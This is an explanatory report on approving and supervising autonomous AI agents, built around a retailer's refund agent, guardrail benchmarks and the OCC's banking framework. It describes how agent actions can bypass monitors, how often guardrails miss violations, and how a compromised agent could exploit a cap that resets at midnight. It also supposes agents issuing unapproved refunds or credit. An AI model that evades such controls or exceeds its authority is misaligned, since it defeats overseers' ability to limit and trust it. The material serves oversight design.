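The bound is much weaker for large refunds, which are the ones the retailer has to decide about. Only 300 of the 3,000 refunds were above $100, so even if the checks were perfect, the failure rate among large refunds could still be 1 percent. A refund that an employee refused has to count as a failure, because the retailer wants to know what the agent would do alone.

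A single failure raises the upper bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, as Cook (2023) calculates in *First time seeing a rare event*. With one bad refund among 3,000, the retailer could no longer rule out 78 a year instead of 50, and another 1,700 clean refunds would bring the bound back to 0.1 percent. Demoting an agent to Intern after one incident makes sense mainly because the cause may still be present, as the change in the bound alone seems too small to justify it. An agent that has misread a clause in the returns policy will misread it again. The retailer can restore the agent's level once somebody has found and fixed the cause, without waiting for the 1,700 clean refunds.

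### Why the risk may be higher

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, explains that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. An agent's refunds meet neither condition.

The probability changes whenever somebody updates the model or gives the agent a new tool. Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. The 3,000 refunds were clean, but if the supplier replaced the model last night, they are evidence about a different agent. Evidence can also stop applying because the agent's surroundings change. In one of his examples, a trading agent has passed its tests in calm markets, and a severe disruption makes those results irrelevant even though nobody has altered the agent.

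An agent's early cases are often easier because a careful company starts with simple work. GovTech, for example, started with its own trained staff and less critical systems. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but it also makes the first months a poor guide to later ones. Fraudsters also adapt, so if word spreads that the retailer now pays $150 claims without human review, it will receive more false ones.

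Failures can also happen together. If somebody uploads the wrong returns policy, every refund that day may be bad. The retailer then has evidence from 15 independent days rather than 3,000 independent refunds. After 15 clean days, as many as 18 percent of days could still be bad, or about 45 a year. That figure comes from the exact formula, which gives a slightly lower result than 3/n for so few trials.

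The retailer could not collect a long enough record to rule out rare disasters. To show that a disaster happens no more than once in a million refunds, it would need three million refunds without one, which would take 60 years.

### Improving the evidence

Defenders of staged authority can accept all of these problems and collect better evidence. Planted errors can show how often reviewers miss failures. Weber and Taneja recommend "periodic seeded checks" of reviewers, and the retailer can use the results in its calculation. If employees caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate might be as low as 50 percent, and the cautious bound for 3,000 clean refunds would be 100 bad ones a year. If the agent's early cases were easy, the retailer can also test it with fake claims that are as hard as it likes. It can send 300 claims for expensive coats with forged photographs in a week, while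 real customers might take years to produce as many. The retailer learns how the agent handles such claims, but not how often they will arrive.

Organisations can deal with updates by re-testing the agent after each change. According to Agentic Trust, an agent's evaluation starts again from the beginning under the Cloud Security Alliance's framework when the agent gets a new model. This is the safest rule, but it limits how good a record can become. If the supplier changed the model every 20 working days, the retailer would never have more than 4,000 refunds from one version, which is too few to rule out 37 bad ones a year.

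A less drastic method is to replay old cases. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, suggests re-running saved tests and automatically demoting an agent if its results worsen, for instance after a model upgrade. The retailer could give the new model 3,000 past claims overnight, with no access to the payment system, and compare its decisions with the known outcomes. The replay would not show everything, because the customer in a saved conversation cannot answer a question the old model never asked. Briefly returning the agent to recommending decisions, rather than making them, would help cover that gap.

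IMDA suggests matching the review to the change, with a light review for a reworded prompt and a full review for a new model. It also warns that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system, so the replay is worth running even for a reworded prompt. The retailer should also review the agent's authority when its customers or business change, because replaying old claims won't reveal that the new ones are different.

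Simulated emergencies help the retailer prepare for failures that happen together. It could load a wrong returns policy into a test copy of the system, or send a hundred coordinated false claims, and time how long staff take to notice and stop the payments. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* says companies should test their kill switches and recovery plans every quarter. Cutting the response time from a day to an hour would greatly reduce the losses from each incident. Drills also give some evidence about rare disasters, but only those that somebody has imagined, and they don't establish how likely a disaster is. If an action could cause harm that the retailer could not survive or repair, blocking it through the agent's permissions is better protection than any record of past performance.

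Near misses are usually more common than actual harm, so counting them makes it easier to learn about rare failures. In Malik's system, reversed repairs and overruled decisions can be counted as near misses. The retailer can count calls that the policy engine refuses and refunds that employees reject. A rise in attempts to pay an unfamiliar card would be a warning even if every attempt failed. Counting near misses does not help with mistakes that every control misses.

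Errors caught by a control matter most when the retailer is about to remove that control. Suppose employees had refused two of the 300 large refunds. The retailer would have lost no money, so a record of losses alone would show no errors. But an agent acting alone would have paid both, and at that rate it would pay about 33 bad claims a year.

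## What tests show about the tools and how buyers choose them

Caps, monitors, approval queues and records of safe refunds all rely on software that receives the agent's actions. If an action bypasses this software, the cap does not apply, no employee gets an approval request, and the record looks better than it should. Buyers and sellers therefore disagree about whether the tools check the actions that matter, and there is little published evidence to settle it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them and no internal safety results for 25. Some of their makers may have run tests without publishing the results.

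### Which actions reach the control

The most direct evidence comes from guardscope, the measuring software that Toyoda and colleagues published in November 2026. It tests whether a control receives an action, but doesn't test whether the control then makes the right decision.

The researchers first listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can have an effect, which they call action paths. For example, a request to a tool over the network and a request to another program on the same machine count as separate paths. They also identified eight arrangements of controls that companies use. These range from no control, through gateways and controls inside the harness, to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every program's access to files and networks.

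guardscope then works in two stages:

1. In the static stage, it analyses the source code of a control and predicts whether the control can check each of the 15 paths. It cites the relevant code for every verdict.
2. In the empirical stage, it runs 15 test actions under one of the eight arrangements. A fixed script drives a real harness in place of a language model, so every run contains the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happened, and guardscope compares this record with the control's own log. It classes each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something other than the policy, such as a blocked network connection.

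Before each run, guardscope sends the control an action that the policy forbids, and continues only if the control refuses it. Buyers could run the same check, because a control that has started but is not yet enforcing anything can look healthy on a dashboard.

The researchers measured two gateways (Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and agentgateway), the permission system and policy engine built into a harness called Pi, and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel. Their analysis gives each position a very different reach:

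| Where the control sits | Paths it can always check, out of 15 | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway that carries every tool request | 3 | The full request |
| Inside the harness | 5 | The tool's arguments and, in some designs, its name and the session so far |
| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and similar events |

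The controls that receive the most detail about an agent's actions cover the fewest of the paths those actions can take. Nearly every action on a machine eventually goes through the kernel, while only some pass through any given point above it. But a control in the kernel can detect only a connection to the payment system and cannot distinguish a $140 refund from a $14 one.

In runs that combined a gateway with the harness's own permissions, the controls checked seven of the 15 test actions. ActPlane also checked seven. It could have checked more from its position, but it monitors only some kinds of event. The two sets of seven did not overlap, so a company using both approaches might have checked 14 of the 15, although no run combined them. A second control above the kernel would have been less useful, because five of the 15 paths bypass every position above the kernel. Most of the deployed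 systems that the researchers classified sit above the kernel, and gateways are the largest group.

The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis rather than measurement. A control that receives a fraudulent refund counts as having checked it, even if it approves it.

These totals matter less to the retailer than the paths its own agent can use. The refund agent cannot run code and needs only a few tools. If the payment system accepts the agent's refunds only through the gateway, the gateway can check every one of them, even if it covers only one path in 15. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can use many more paths, so the same gateway would be a much weaker control there.

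### Independent comparisons on agent tasks

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on office work such as publishing a promotion or sending a report. The test includes 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end with the same action, but it breaks a company rule in only one of the two because of something that happened earlier. For example, sending an order notification is harmless if the address belongs to the customer, but it leaks data if the agent has picked up someone else's address along the way. In another 24 tasks, the action itself reveals the violation.

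| Guardrail | Violations stopped: visible in the action | Violations stopped: dependent on earlier steps | Harmless tasks completed | Median delay per action | Cost per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | – |
| Keyword filter | 8% | 0% | 98% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (built for chat) | 8% | 0% | 99% | 96 ms | $0.20 |
| Rules for single steps | 24% | 0% | 98% | – | – |
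| Rules that read the earlier steps | 50% | 8% | 98% | 31 ms | Under $0.10 |
| Language-model judge | 75% | 33% | 96% | – | – |
| GuardAgent (a supervising agent) | 83% | 61% | 94% | 510 ms | $3.20 |

Even GuardAgent, the best of these, let through 39 of the 100 violations that depended on earlier steps. The rules with access to those steps stopped only 8 percent, so access alone is not enough and the software also has to work out what the steps imply.

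The researchers' own auditor lists the relevant facts about an action, such as the recipient and whether anyone has approved it, before judging it. It detected 96 of the 100 violations, while a judge that received only the final action detected nine. It also accepted 94 percent of the harmless counterparts, took 430 milliseconds per action and cost $2.80 per thousand actions.

The researchers wrote the 100 violations to make the final action in each look innocent, so the 9% detection rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. They also used the auditor to score the other guardrails, so any bias it has could affect the whole comparison, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

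If the auditor performed equally well on refunds, the retailer could check all 50,000 a year for $140 in computing costs. But a 6 percent false-alarm rate would send about 3,000 good refunds to employees for review. At three minutes each, those reviews would take 150 hours and probably cost far more than the computing.

Cong and colleagues also applied the auditor to four weeks of records from a marketing assistant at an online retailer. The agent did well on the usual measures, completing 92 percent of its tasks and breaking a rule in 8 percent of outcomes. But the auditor's measure of unresolved risk was 61 percent, partly because it included campaign drafts that had incorporated restricted information but had not yet been sent. The researchers replayed the flagged actions in a sandbox and counted only those that produced a violation. This is useful evidence from a real deployment, although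 the auditor only reviewed saved records and did not block any actions.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested controls that come with the agent. They ran six coding agents through 23 tasks containing planted attacks, switched individual controls on and off, and measured both the harm done and the legitimate work completed. All 2,500 trials used the same language model.

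Cutting off network access reduced the share of attack effects that succeeded from 57.1 to 0.8 percent, but it also reduced completed work by 24.5 percentage points, because the agents needed the network for their tasks. A list of permitted commands reduced successful attack effects by 48.1 points and completed work by only 1.5 points. When the agents could skip approval checks, they completed 18.3 points more work, but the share of attack effects that succeeded rose from 29.2 to 95.6 percent. These tests were of coding agents under deliberate attack, so the percentages will not carry over to refunds. The retailer can still expect a narrow restriction to prevent less useful work than a broad one.

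Built-in controls also help only if they are turned on. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 controls, 109 of which were off until the user enabled them. For closed-source products, public evidence did not resolve more than half of the researchers' questions about controls.

### Developers' own figures

*AgentTrust* reports that its tool reached the right verdict on 95.0 percent of actions in its own benchmark, missed 5.4 percent of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of safe ones. Its checks take less than two milliseconds, while the tools that call a language model take roughly 200 to 600. In the same test, NeMo Guardrails blocked 96.2 percent of safe actions. The NeMo check tested was designed for chatbot conversations, so the result shows how poorly a chatbot filter can work on an agent's commands, not that NeMo Guardrails is a bad product.

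Most published tests focus on attacks, but *GuardianAgentBench* tests for ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a necessary tool or calling one unnecessarily. Vaughan (2026), in *GuardianAgentBench and the Structural Guardrail Advantage*, reports that its guardrails recovered 19.9 percent of failures across 580 scenarios and added 0.5 percent false positives. The guardrails therefore rarely disrupt correct work, but they leave about four fifths of failures uncorrected. The benchmark's developers also built the guardrails, so an outside test might give a less favourable result.

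Claude Code's auto mode is the best example of how much results depend on the test. In tests by Anthropic and by Sistla and colleagues, it missed between 8 and 17 percent of what it should have blocked. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which it missed up to 81 percent and 36.8 percent of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

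These figures may all be correct, because the tests contained different actions. A miss rate means little to a buyer who does not know which actions the test contained, who chose them and how many reached the product. The developer may also have tuned the product on similar cases before testing it.

### Choosing a product

A company probably starts looking for these tools when an agent first gets permission to change something, when an incident or auditor exposes a gap, or when nobody can say how many agents the company has. Each situation calls for a different tool. A company that has lost track of its agents needs software to find them, while a retailer that already knows where its agent is may mainly need to control payments.

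Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a buying guide by the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe, similarly distinguishes reach from authority. One product might list every AI system in a company but be able to stop only a few of them, while another might reliably block a tool call without connecting it to the business rule it breaks. The guide considers 46 vendors and product families and compares 23 offers, using public evidence from the vendors rather than tests. Hinchcliffe advises buyers to decide where their controls must act and then choose a product, because a single screen does not prove that there is a working control behind it.

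The guide addresses chief information officers, but one department should not make this decision alone. Security staff can judge coverage, and the engineers who run the agent can judge delay and maintenance. At the retailer, the manager responsible for refunds should set the acceptable numbers of missed frauds and wrongly blocked customers. If security staff chose alone, they might favour the strictest product, because the complaints from honest customers would go to someone else. (Approving the agent itself is a separate decision.)

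A trial on the retailer's own refunds would tell it more than any published benchmark. It should measure:

- **Coverage.** The payment system records every refund, so the product's log should contain a matching decision for each one. A refund without a match bypassed the control.
- **Harmful cases caught.** The retailer can plant wrong refund requests with payment disabled, and run them with the product switched off as well.
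- **Good refunds blocked**, together with the time employees spend releasing them.
- **Delay**, including the slowest cases. The auditor in *LatentRiskBench* had a median of 430 milliseconds, but one action in 20 took 1.9 seconds or more.
- **Failure.** Someone should disconnect the product during the trial and find out whether refunds stop or go through unchecked.

Small trials can't separate similar products. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each product needs about this many planted cases:

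n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The retailer would need 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196, cases to tell a product that catches 90 percent from one that catches 80 percent, and about 680 to tell 90 percent from 85 percent. The formula assumes that each product gets different cases. Giving both products the same cases usually reduces the number needed.

The retailer must also decide whether any product is worth its price. If ten harmful refunds in 25 working days cost $1,100, the annual loss is $11,000. A product that caught 80 percent of them would save at most $8,800 a year, which is less than an expensive licence would cost. Protection against rare disasters is a better reason to buy. A compromised agent could pay out $20,000 in a day without approval, even with the caps, and a leak of customers' addresses could cost more.

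For one agent with a few tools, the retailer could reasonably rely on limits in the payment system, a restricted credential and the logs it already keeps. It could add its own small check where those controls leave a gap. Buying a tool makes more sense when a company has many agents, uses several suppliers or lacks engineers to maintain the checks. Open-source tools, which make up 42 of the 102 in the Agent Security Index, are an option between building and buying, but the company must still maintain whatever it installs.

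*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail that its developers run on live traffic and test on both adversarial requests and requests outside an agent's proper work. In one comparison, the result with the fewest wrongly approved requests had 20, but it also had 82 wrongly blocked requests. Another result had 47 wrongly approved and 36 wrongly blocked. A company that builds its own guardrail can choose between such results according to how much harm each kind of error would do. The developers have published their test set but keep the guardrail's live instructions secret for security and commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot fully check the version in use.

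### Independent or built in

On 25 February 2026 the analyst firm Gartner published its first *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, its term for supervising agents. According to The Hacker News, the guide requires three core capabilities:

- **Visibility and traceability:** the company can follow what each agent does.
- **Continuous assurance and evaluation:** the company keeps checking that its agents remain secure and comply with its rules.
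- **Runtime inspection and enforcement:** software compares actions with the agent's goals and the company's policies, and prevents unintended behaviour.

Gartner argues that companies will need supervision independent of any one supplier. An agent may run on one company's cloud, call tools from a second and hand part of its task to an agent from a third. Each supplier can supervise the work on its own platform, but none can enforce a rule across all of them. A supplier may also be slow to publicise its own agent's failures, which gives buyers another reason to want a separate record.

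The article in The Hacker News was contributed by Orchid Security, which sells identity software for agents and invites readers to request copies of the guide. Orchid benefits if readers accept the case for independent products. Gartner also has an interest because it coined the term and sells research about the market. These interests do not make the argument wrong, and Gartner's market guides do not rank products. But Orchid's article contains no test in which an independent product caught more than a built-in one.

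There is a good case for built-in controls. In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a control inside the harness covered more paths than a gateway and could receive more of the agent's session. Zhu and colleagues found in tests that some built-in controls prevent a lot of harm. With a built-in control, the company also doesn't have to send customers' data to another firm. Orchid concedes that embedded controls are often easier to switch on and can act faster, and that gateways give a false sense of security when teams bypass them.

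A separately owned supervisor may still run on the same language model as the agent, so its judgement may not be independent. It can also make its own mistakes. IT Brew reports that Gartner wants companies to monitor their guardian agents and keep unalterable, timestamped logs of those agents' actions.

Built-in controls look like the better starting point for the retailer, because the payment system is already independent of the agent's supplier and can enforce the most important limits. A bank with dozens of agents on several platforms has a stronger reason to buy an independent product, because otherwise it would have to maintain the same rule in several places and combine the logs itself.

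### Adoption, spending and takeovers

Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The shares for any one part of the business were much smaller, ranging from 12 percent in IT to 3 percent in manufacturing.

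McKinsey advises companies on AI, and the people who answer such surveys may be more interested in AI than most. Gartner (2025) polled an even narrower group, 147 technology leaders at one of its webinars in May 2025, and found that 28 percent had deployed agents. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing their results does not show a trend.

Spending on supervision appears to lag well behind spending on agents. Gartner estimates that companies spend less than 1 percent of their agent budgets on guardian agents and forecasts that this will reach 5 to 7 percent by 2028, according to IT Brew. Most deployments of guardian agents were still prototypes or pilots when Gartner published its guide. The spending estimate understates what companies spend on control because it leaves out ordinary access controls and the time employees spend approving actions.

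In 2025 Gartner predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15 percent of the market for agents by 2030. It now also expects that by 2029 they will allow more than 70 percent of companies to drop about half of the older security systems that protect agents' activities. These forecasts alone are not a good enough reason for a buyer to cancel an existing system.

Large security companies are buying specialist vendors. In November 2026, the Agent Security Index listed 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. Check Point now sells Lakera's guardrails, SentinelOne sells Prompt Security, and F5 sells what used to be CalypsoAI. A larger owner may offer better support, but may also raise the price or fold the product into a platform the customer doesn't use. Buyers can protect themselves by keeping their rules and logs in a form they can move to another product.

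### Tests that could settle the matter

Chatbot filters already have something close to a shared independent test, called GuardBench. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built it from 40 datasets to measure how well software recognises harmful prompts and answers. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's own models took six of the top ten places. IBM had a reason to publicise this result, but it did not write the test. GuardBench does not cover agents' actions, and a fixed set of prompts cannot measure how much of a company's live activity a product misses.

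Monitoring tools for agents need an equivalent test on live deployments. Outside testers could recruit several companies and give each product a copy of the same traffic, with harmful requests planted in it and their effects disabled. They would publish the share of actions that reached each product, and could measure that share using Guardscope's comparison of logs. They would also publish the harmful actions each product caught, the legitimate ones it would have blocked, and its delay and cost. Companies would need to protect their customers' data, and the testers would have to repeat the work after major updates.

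To settle the argument over independence, the testers could then randomly assign some agents to use only their built-in controls, fully switched on, and others to add an independent product. If the independent product prevented much more harm without blocking much more good work, Gartner's advice would be right for that kind of agent. If it made little difference, those companies would do better to configure the controls they already have.

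## How an organisation decides whether to approve a high-stakes use

The retailer can learn from a trial how many bad refunds its controls miss, but it still has to decide how many to tolerate. Two managers can accept the same results and still disagree about whether to let the agent pay customers, because they disagree about how much the company can afford to lose or who has the authority to take that risk.

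An employee who releases the $140 refund for the torn coat approves one payment, while whoever approves the use lets the agent make thousands of payments that nobody will check first. Whoever approves the use is judging that its residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place, falls within the organisation's risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is the amount and kind of loss an organisation is prepared to accept from a use (banks usually call it risk appetite).

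### Who decides at a large bank

Large American banks divide the work of making such judgements under guidelines that predate AI agents. The guidelines come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, and give separate roles to front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit. If the payments department wants an agent, it makes the proposal and remains responsible for the risks. Risk managers from outside the department challenge the proposal, and auditors later check whether both groups did their work properly.

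The OCC's guidelines ask a bank's board to set limits by reviewing and approving the bank's risk framework and risk appetite statement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Staff can then check whether a proposed agent fits within limits the board has already approved. The OCC has proposed confining the guidelines to the eight or so largest and most complex banks, though it could apply them to others in exceptional cases.

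This separation helps because nobody involved is neutral. The payments department gets the savings, and its manager may already have promised them. The risk managers share the blame for a failure and get little credit for the savings, so they have a reason to refuse. When they disagree, somebody senior to both has to decide.

When a committee approves an agent, it can still be unclear who is responsible for it. An opinion article in American Banker asks whether a bank could tell its regulator, without making a phone call first, which person, rather than which committee or function, is accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The retailer has no risk department, but it can copy the arrangement by having the refunds manager propose the agent, an engineer who did not build it look for reasons to refuse, and the finance director decide.

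### What the OCC told its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in their ordinary business. The bulletin announcing it, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the US government's new name for AI, so the framework covers today's systems, not only hypothetical superhuman ones. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks.

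The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
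| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight (approval or supervision); cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; legal compliance; model risk management |
| Oversight | Who watches the agent and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight (approval or supervision); performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep critical work going | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
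| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear twice, so the table has eighteen entries.

Banks would already know many of these headings, but agents change what they involve. Model risk management, for example, covers a bank's checks on its statistical models. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or a supplier update. Data governance extends to the data an agent creates, such as prompts and logs, and a bank may need to reconsider privacy whenever the model, provider or purpose changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank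 Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under cybersecurity, a bank may count the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average results.

Compliance risk includes false statements to customers about fees or interest rates. Vendor risk includes suppliers the bank has never dealt with, because a vendor may have built its product on another company's model. The bank generally remains accountable even then, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The article advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important actions, including tool calls, approvals and overrides. Audits may need to be more frequent for uses that are consequential or change quickly, and internal reports may cover incidents, exceptions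 to controls and compensation for customers.

The resilience pillar deals with a problem that ordinary plans for computer failures can miss. According to another article in National Law Review, an agent can take harmful actions while running normally in a technical sense. For example, an agent that keeps paying the wrong people doesn't set off the alarm that a server crash would. The suggested safeguards include rate limits, ways to suspend the agent, and circuit breakers, which stop it automatically when some measure crosses a limit.

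The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under it, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A payment agent's mistakes therefore count as operational risk and a lending agent's as credit risk, within limits the bank already has. This avoids applying two competing limits to the same loss. The drawback is that nobody has to add up the total that all the bank's agents could lose. The framework expressly does not require banks to define a separate AI risk appetite, though Morrison Foerster notes that a board may set one.

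Banks will probably read the OCC's AI examiner framework carefully even though it isn't binding. Under the OCC's rule on guidance, examiners may not formally criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they may cite it as an example of sound conduct. A formal finding, called a matter requiring attention, requires either an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). A bank could ignore every component of the framework without breaking a rule, but if its payment agent then broke the law, the bank would have to explain why it had ignored them.

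### How the risk tiers work

A risk tier is a class of uses that must meet the same set of controls. The last section of the framework sets out a method for sorting uses into tiers, which the OCC calls illustrative. For each use, an examiner may consider:

- how serious a wrong decision would be, and whether the bank could reverse it
- the possible effect on customers, finances, legal compliance and operations
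- how much the system does by itself, and what its permissions allow
- how sensitive its data are
- whether anyone can explain or trace its outputs
- whether the bank built the system or relies on a supplier.

The method has no compulsory scoring formula, so the examiner has to weigh these factors against each other. Crowell & Moring give the four tiers as follows:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
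|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly; little or no reversibility; high financial or customer impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing a fraud hold; market access |
| 2. High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person supervises; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages an agent sends to customers; closing money-laundering alerts; code assistance that changes internal code or access to data |
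| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited sensitive data; reversible | Summarising documents for a credit memo; research with an agent's help |
| 4. Low | No exposure of customer or financial data; no direct action; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools; code assistance; general questions from employees |

Code assistance appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4 because the risk depends on what the assistant can change rather than on how the product is labelled.

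The OCC likewise says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Suppose the retailer has a thirty-line script that refunds every order the warehouse marks as returned. If a faulty update marks 10,000 orders of $80 each overnight, the script pays out $800,000 by morning. A far more sophisticated model that drafts replies to customers might write 10,000 bad ones in the same night, but no customer receives one until an employee sends it.

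*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its capabilities. This is one reason why an agent's capabilities don't determine its tier. The retailer could turn the drafting model into a payment agent in an afternoon by giving it a credential, which would move it to a much higher tier without making it more capable.

The comparison has limits. The drafting model is safe only while employees read the drafts before sending them. Capability also matters when two agents have the same permissions, because the more capable one may make fewer mistakes but may also be better at getting around a refusal. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, treats capability as one part of the decision, alongside the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. That seems a better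 rule for an approver than ignoring capability altogether.

People also disagree about how rigid tiers should be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), writing about advanced AI in general, describes tiers that each require specific precautions, and argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. The OCC assigns no fixed controls to its tiers, which suits an agency that supervises banks of very different sizes. Within a single company, fixed minimum controls are probably better, because otherwise project teams will argue that their agents are exceptions.

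Even fixed tiers can mislead if they group unlike things together. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that in the early 2000s investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt, the top rating, as low risk, whether it came from a solid company or from a pool of complicated mortgage-linked securities. An organisation could make a similar mistake with ten Tier 3 agents that all run on the same model. Each agent's tier may be correct, but a bad update to the model could make all ten fail on the same day.

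An agent's tier depends partly on how much human oversight it has, so a department can lower the tier by adding an approver. If the approver accepts every request without checking it, this does not reduce the risk. It is safer to classify the agent first by what it could do if its controls failed, then decide which controls that tier needs, and then estimate the risk that remains.

### An approval for the refund agent

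Before the refund agent got its present authority, it only proposed refunds, and employees approved or refused every one. The refunds manager wanted it to pay refunds of up to $100 without asking. The retailer is not a bank, so the OCC does not regulate it, but the same steps work for this decision.

The manager starts with a statement of purpose. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) picks out the OCC's suggestion that a bank state an agent's boundaries in terms somebody can test. "Handles refunds efficiently" fails that test. A better version would read: the agent may refund an order once, for no more than the purchase price, to the card used for payment; it may pay up to $100 without approval, and no more than 200 refunds a day; it may not issue store credit, change prices or email anyone except the customer named in the order. An engineer can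 try to make the agent break each clause. (Mayer Brown's own example is stricter, a customer service agent that may answer enquiries and book appointments but may not issue refunds at all.)

The OCC adds that a bank may treat any activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the agent gave a deserving customer $50 in store credit that it wasn't approved to give, the retailer should investigate why its controls didn't prevent it.

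The retailer next assigns the agent to Tier 1 and asks for its strictest set of controls, because the agent acts directly and the retailer can't reliably get a payment back. The OCC also lists "autonomous payment agent" as an example of Tier 1. The manager might argue for Tier 2 because the agent makes only small refunds and an employee handles the large ones, but both of those facts depend on controls that could fail.

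The manager has evidence from 3,000 proposals made over three weeks, among which employees found no bad refunds. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be 0.1 percent. The manager also has the product trial results, which include a comparison of the payment system's records with the policy engine's log.

The engineer who challenges the proposal should look for ways it could fail rather than check that the documents are complete. Suppose she reads the code for the daily cap and finds that the count resets at midnight. A compromised agent could pay out $20,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $20,000 at 12:05 a.m. A cap that counts the last 24 hours would easily fix this, but no benchmark score would have revealed the problem. She might also ask whether three quiet weeks in spring are good evidence of how the agent will perform in the week after Christmas.

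### Pricing ordinary errors and a runaway

The finance director can now put a figure on the residual risk. The expected loss is the average loss over many imaginary years, which she gets by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results:

expected yearly loss = Σ probability × loss

The cost of ordinary errors is easy to estimate. If 0.1 percent of 50,000 annual refunds are wrong, the retailer makes 50 bad refunds a year, which cost $4,000 at $80 each. The retailer also considers a runaway, in which an attacker or a software fault makes the agent refund large numbers of orders. Suppose it puts the chance at 0.5 percent a year and the loss at $5 million, or 62,500 refunds of $80.

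| | No daily cap | Capped at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Runaway | 0.5% × $5,000,000 = $25,000 | 0.5% × $20,000 = $100 |
| Expected yearly loss | $29,000 | $4,100 |

Without the cap, a runaway accounts for 86 percent of the expected loss, even though it will probably never happen. The cap would take perhaps a day to build and would save an average of $24,900 a year. Halving the agent's error rate might take months and would save an average of $2,000 a year. Even if ordinary errors cost $11,000 a year, as they would at the higher rate used earlier to judge monitoring products, the runaway would still account for most of the expected loss.

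The figures are also least reliable for rare, large losses. The retailer can count ordinary errors, but its 0.5 percent chance of a runaway is a guess. To support that figure with experience alone, it would need about 600 years without a runaway. If the true chance were 2 percent, the expected loss from a runaway would be $100,000 without the cap and $400 with it. With the cap, the director can be badly wrong about the probability and still make a sound decision, which is a better reason for having it than the average saving.

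She should still check that somebody would stop the agent within a day, because the $20,000 limit is daily and doesn't cap the total loss. If nobody noticed for five days, the loss would reach $100,000 and the expected cost would be $500. That is still much less than $25,000, but a company that leaves its agent running over a long holiday should use the larger figure.

### What refusing would cost

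If the finance director refuses, employees go on checking all 200 refunds a day instead of only the 20 large ones. This takes an extra nine hours a day, or 2,250 hours a year. If an employee's time costs $30 an hour, refusing costs $67,500 a year.

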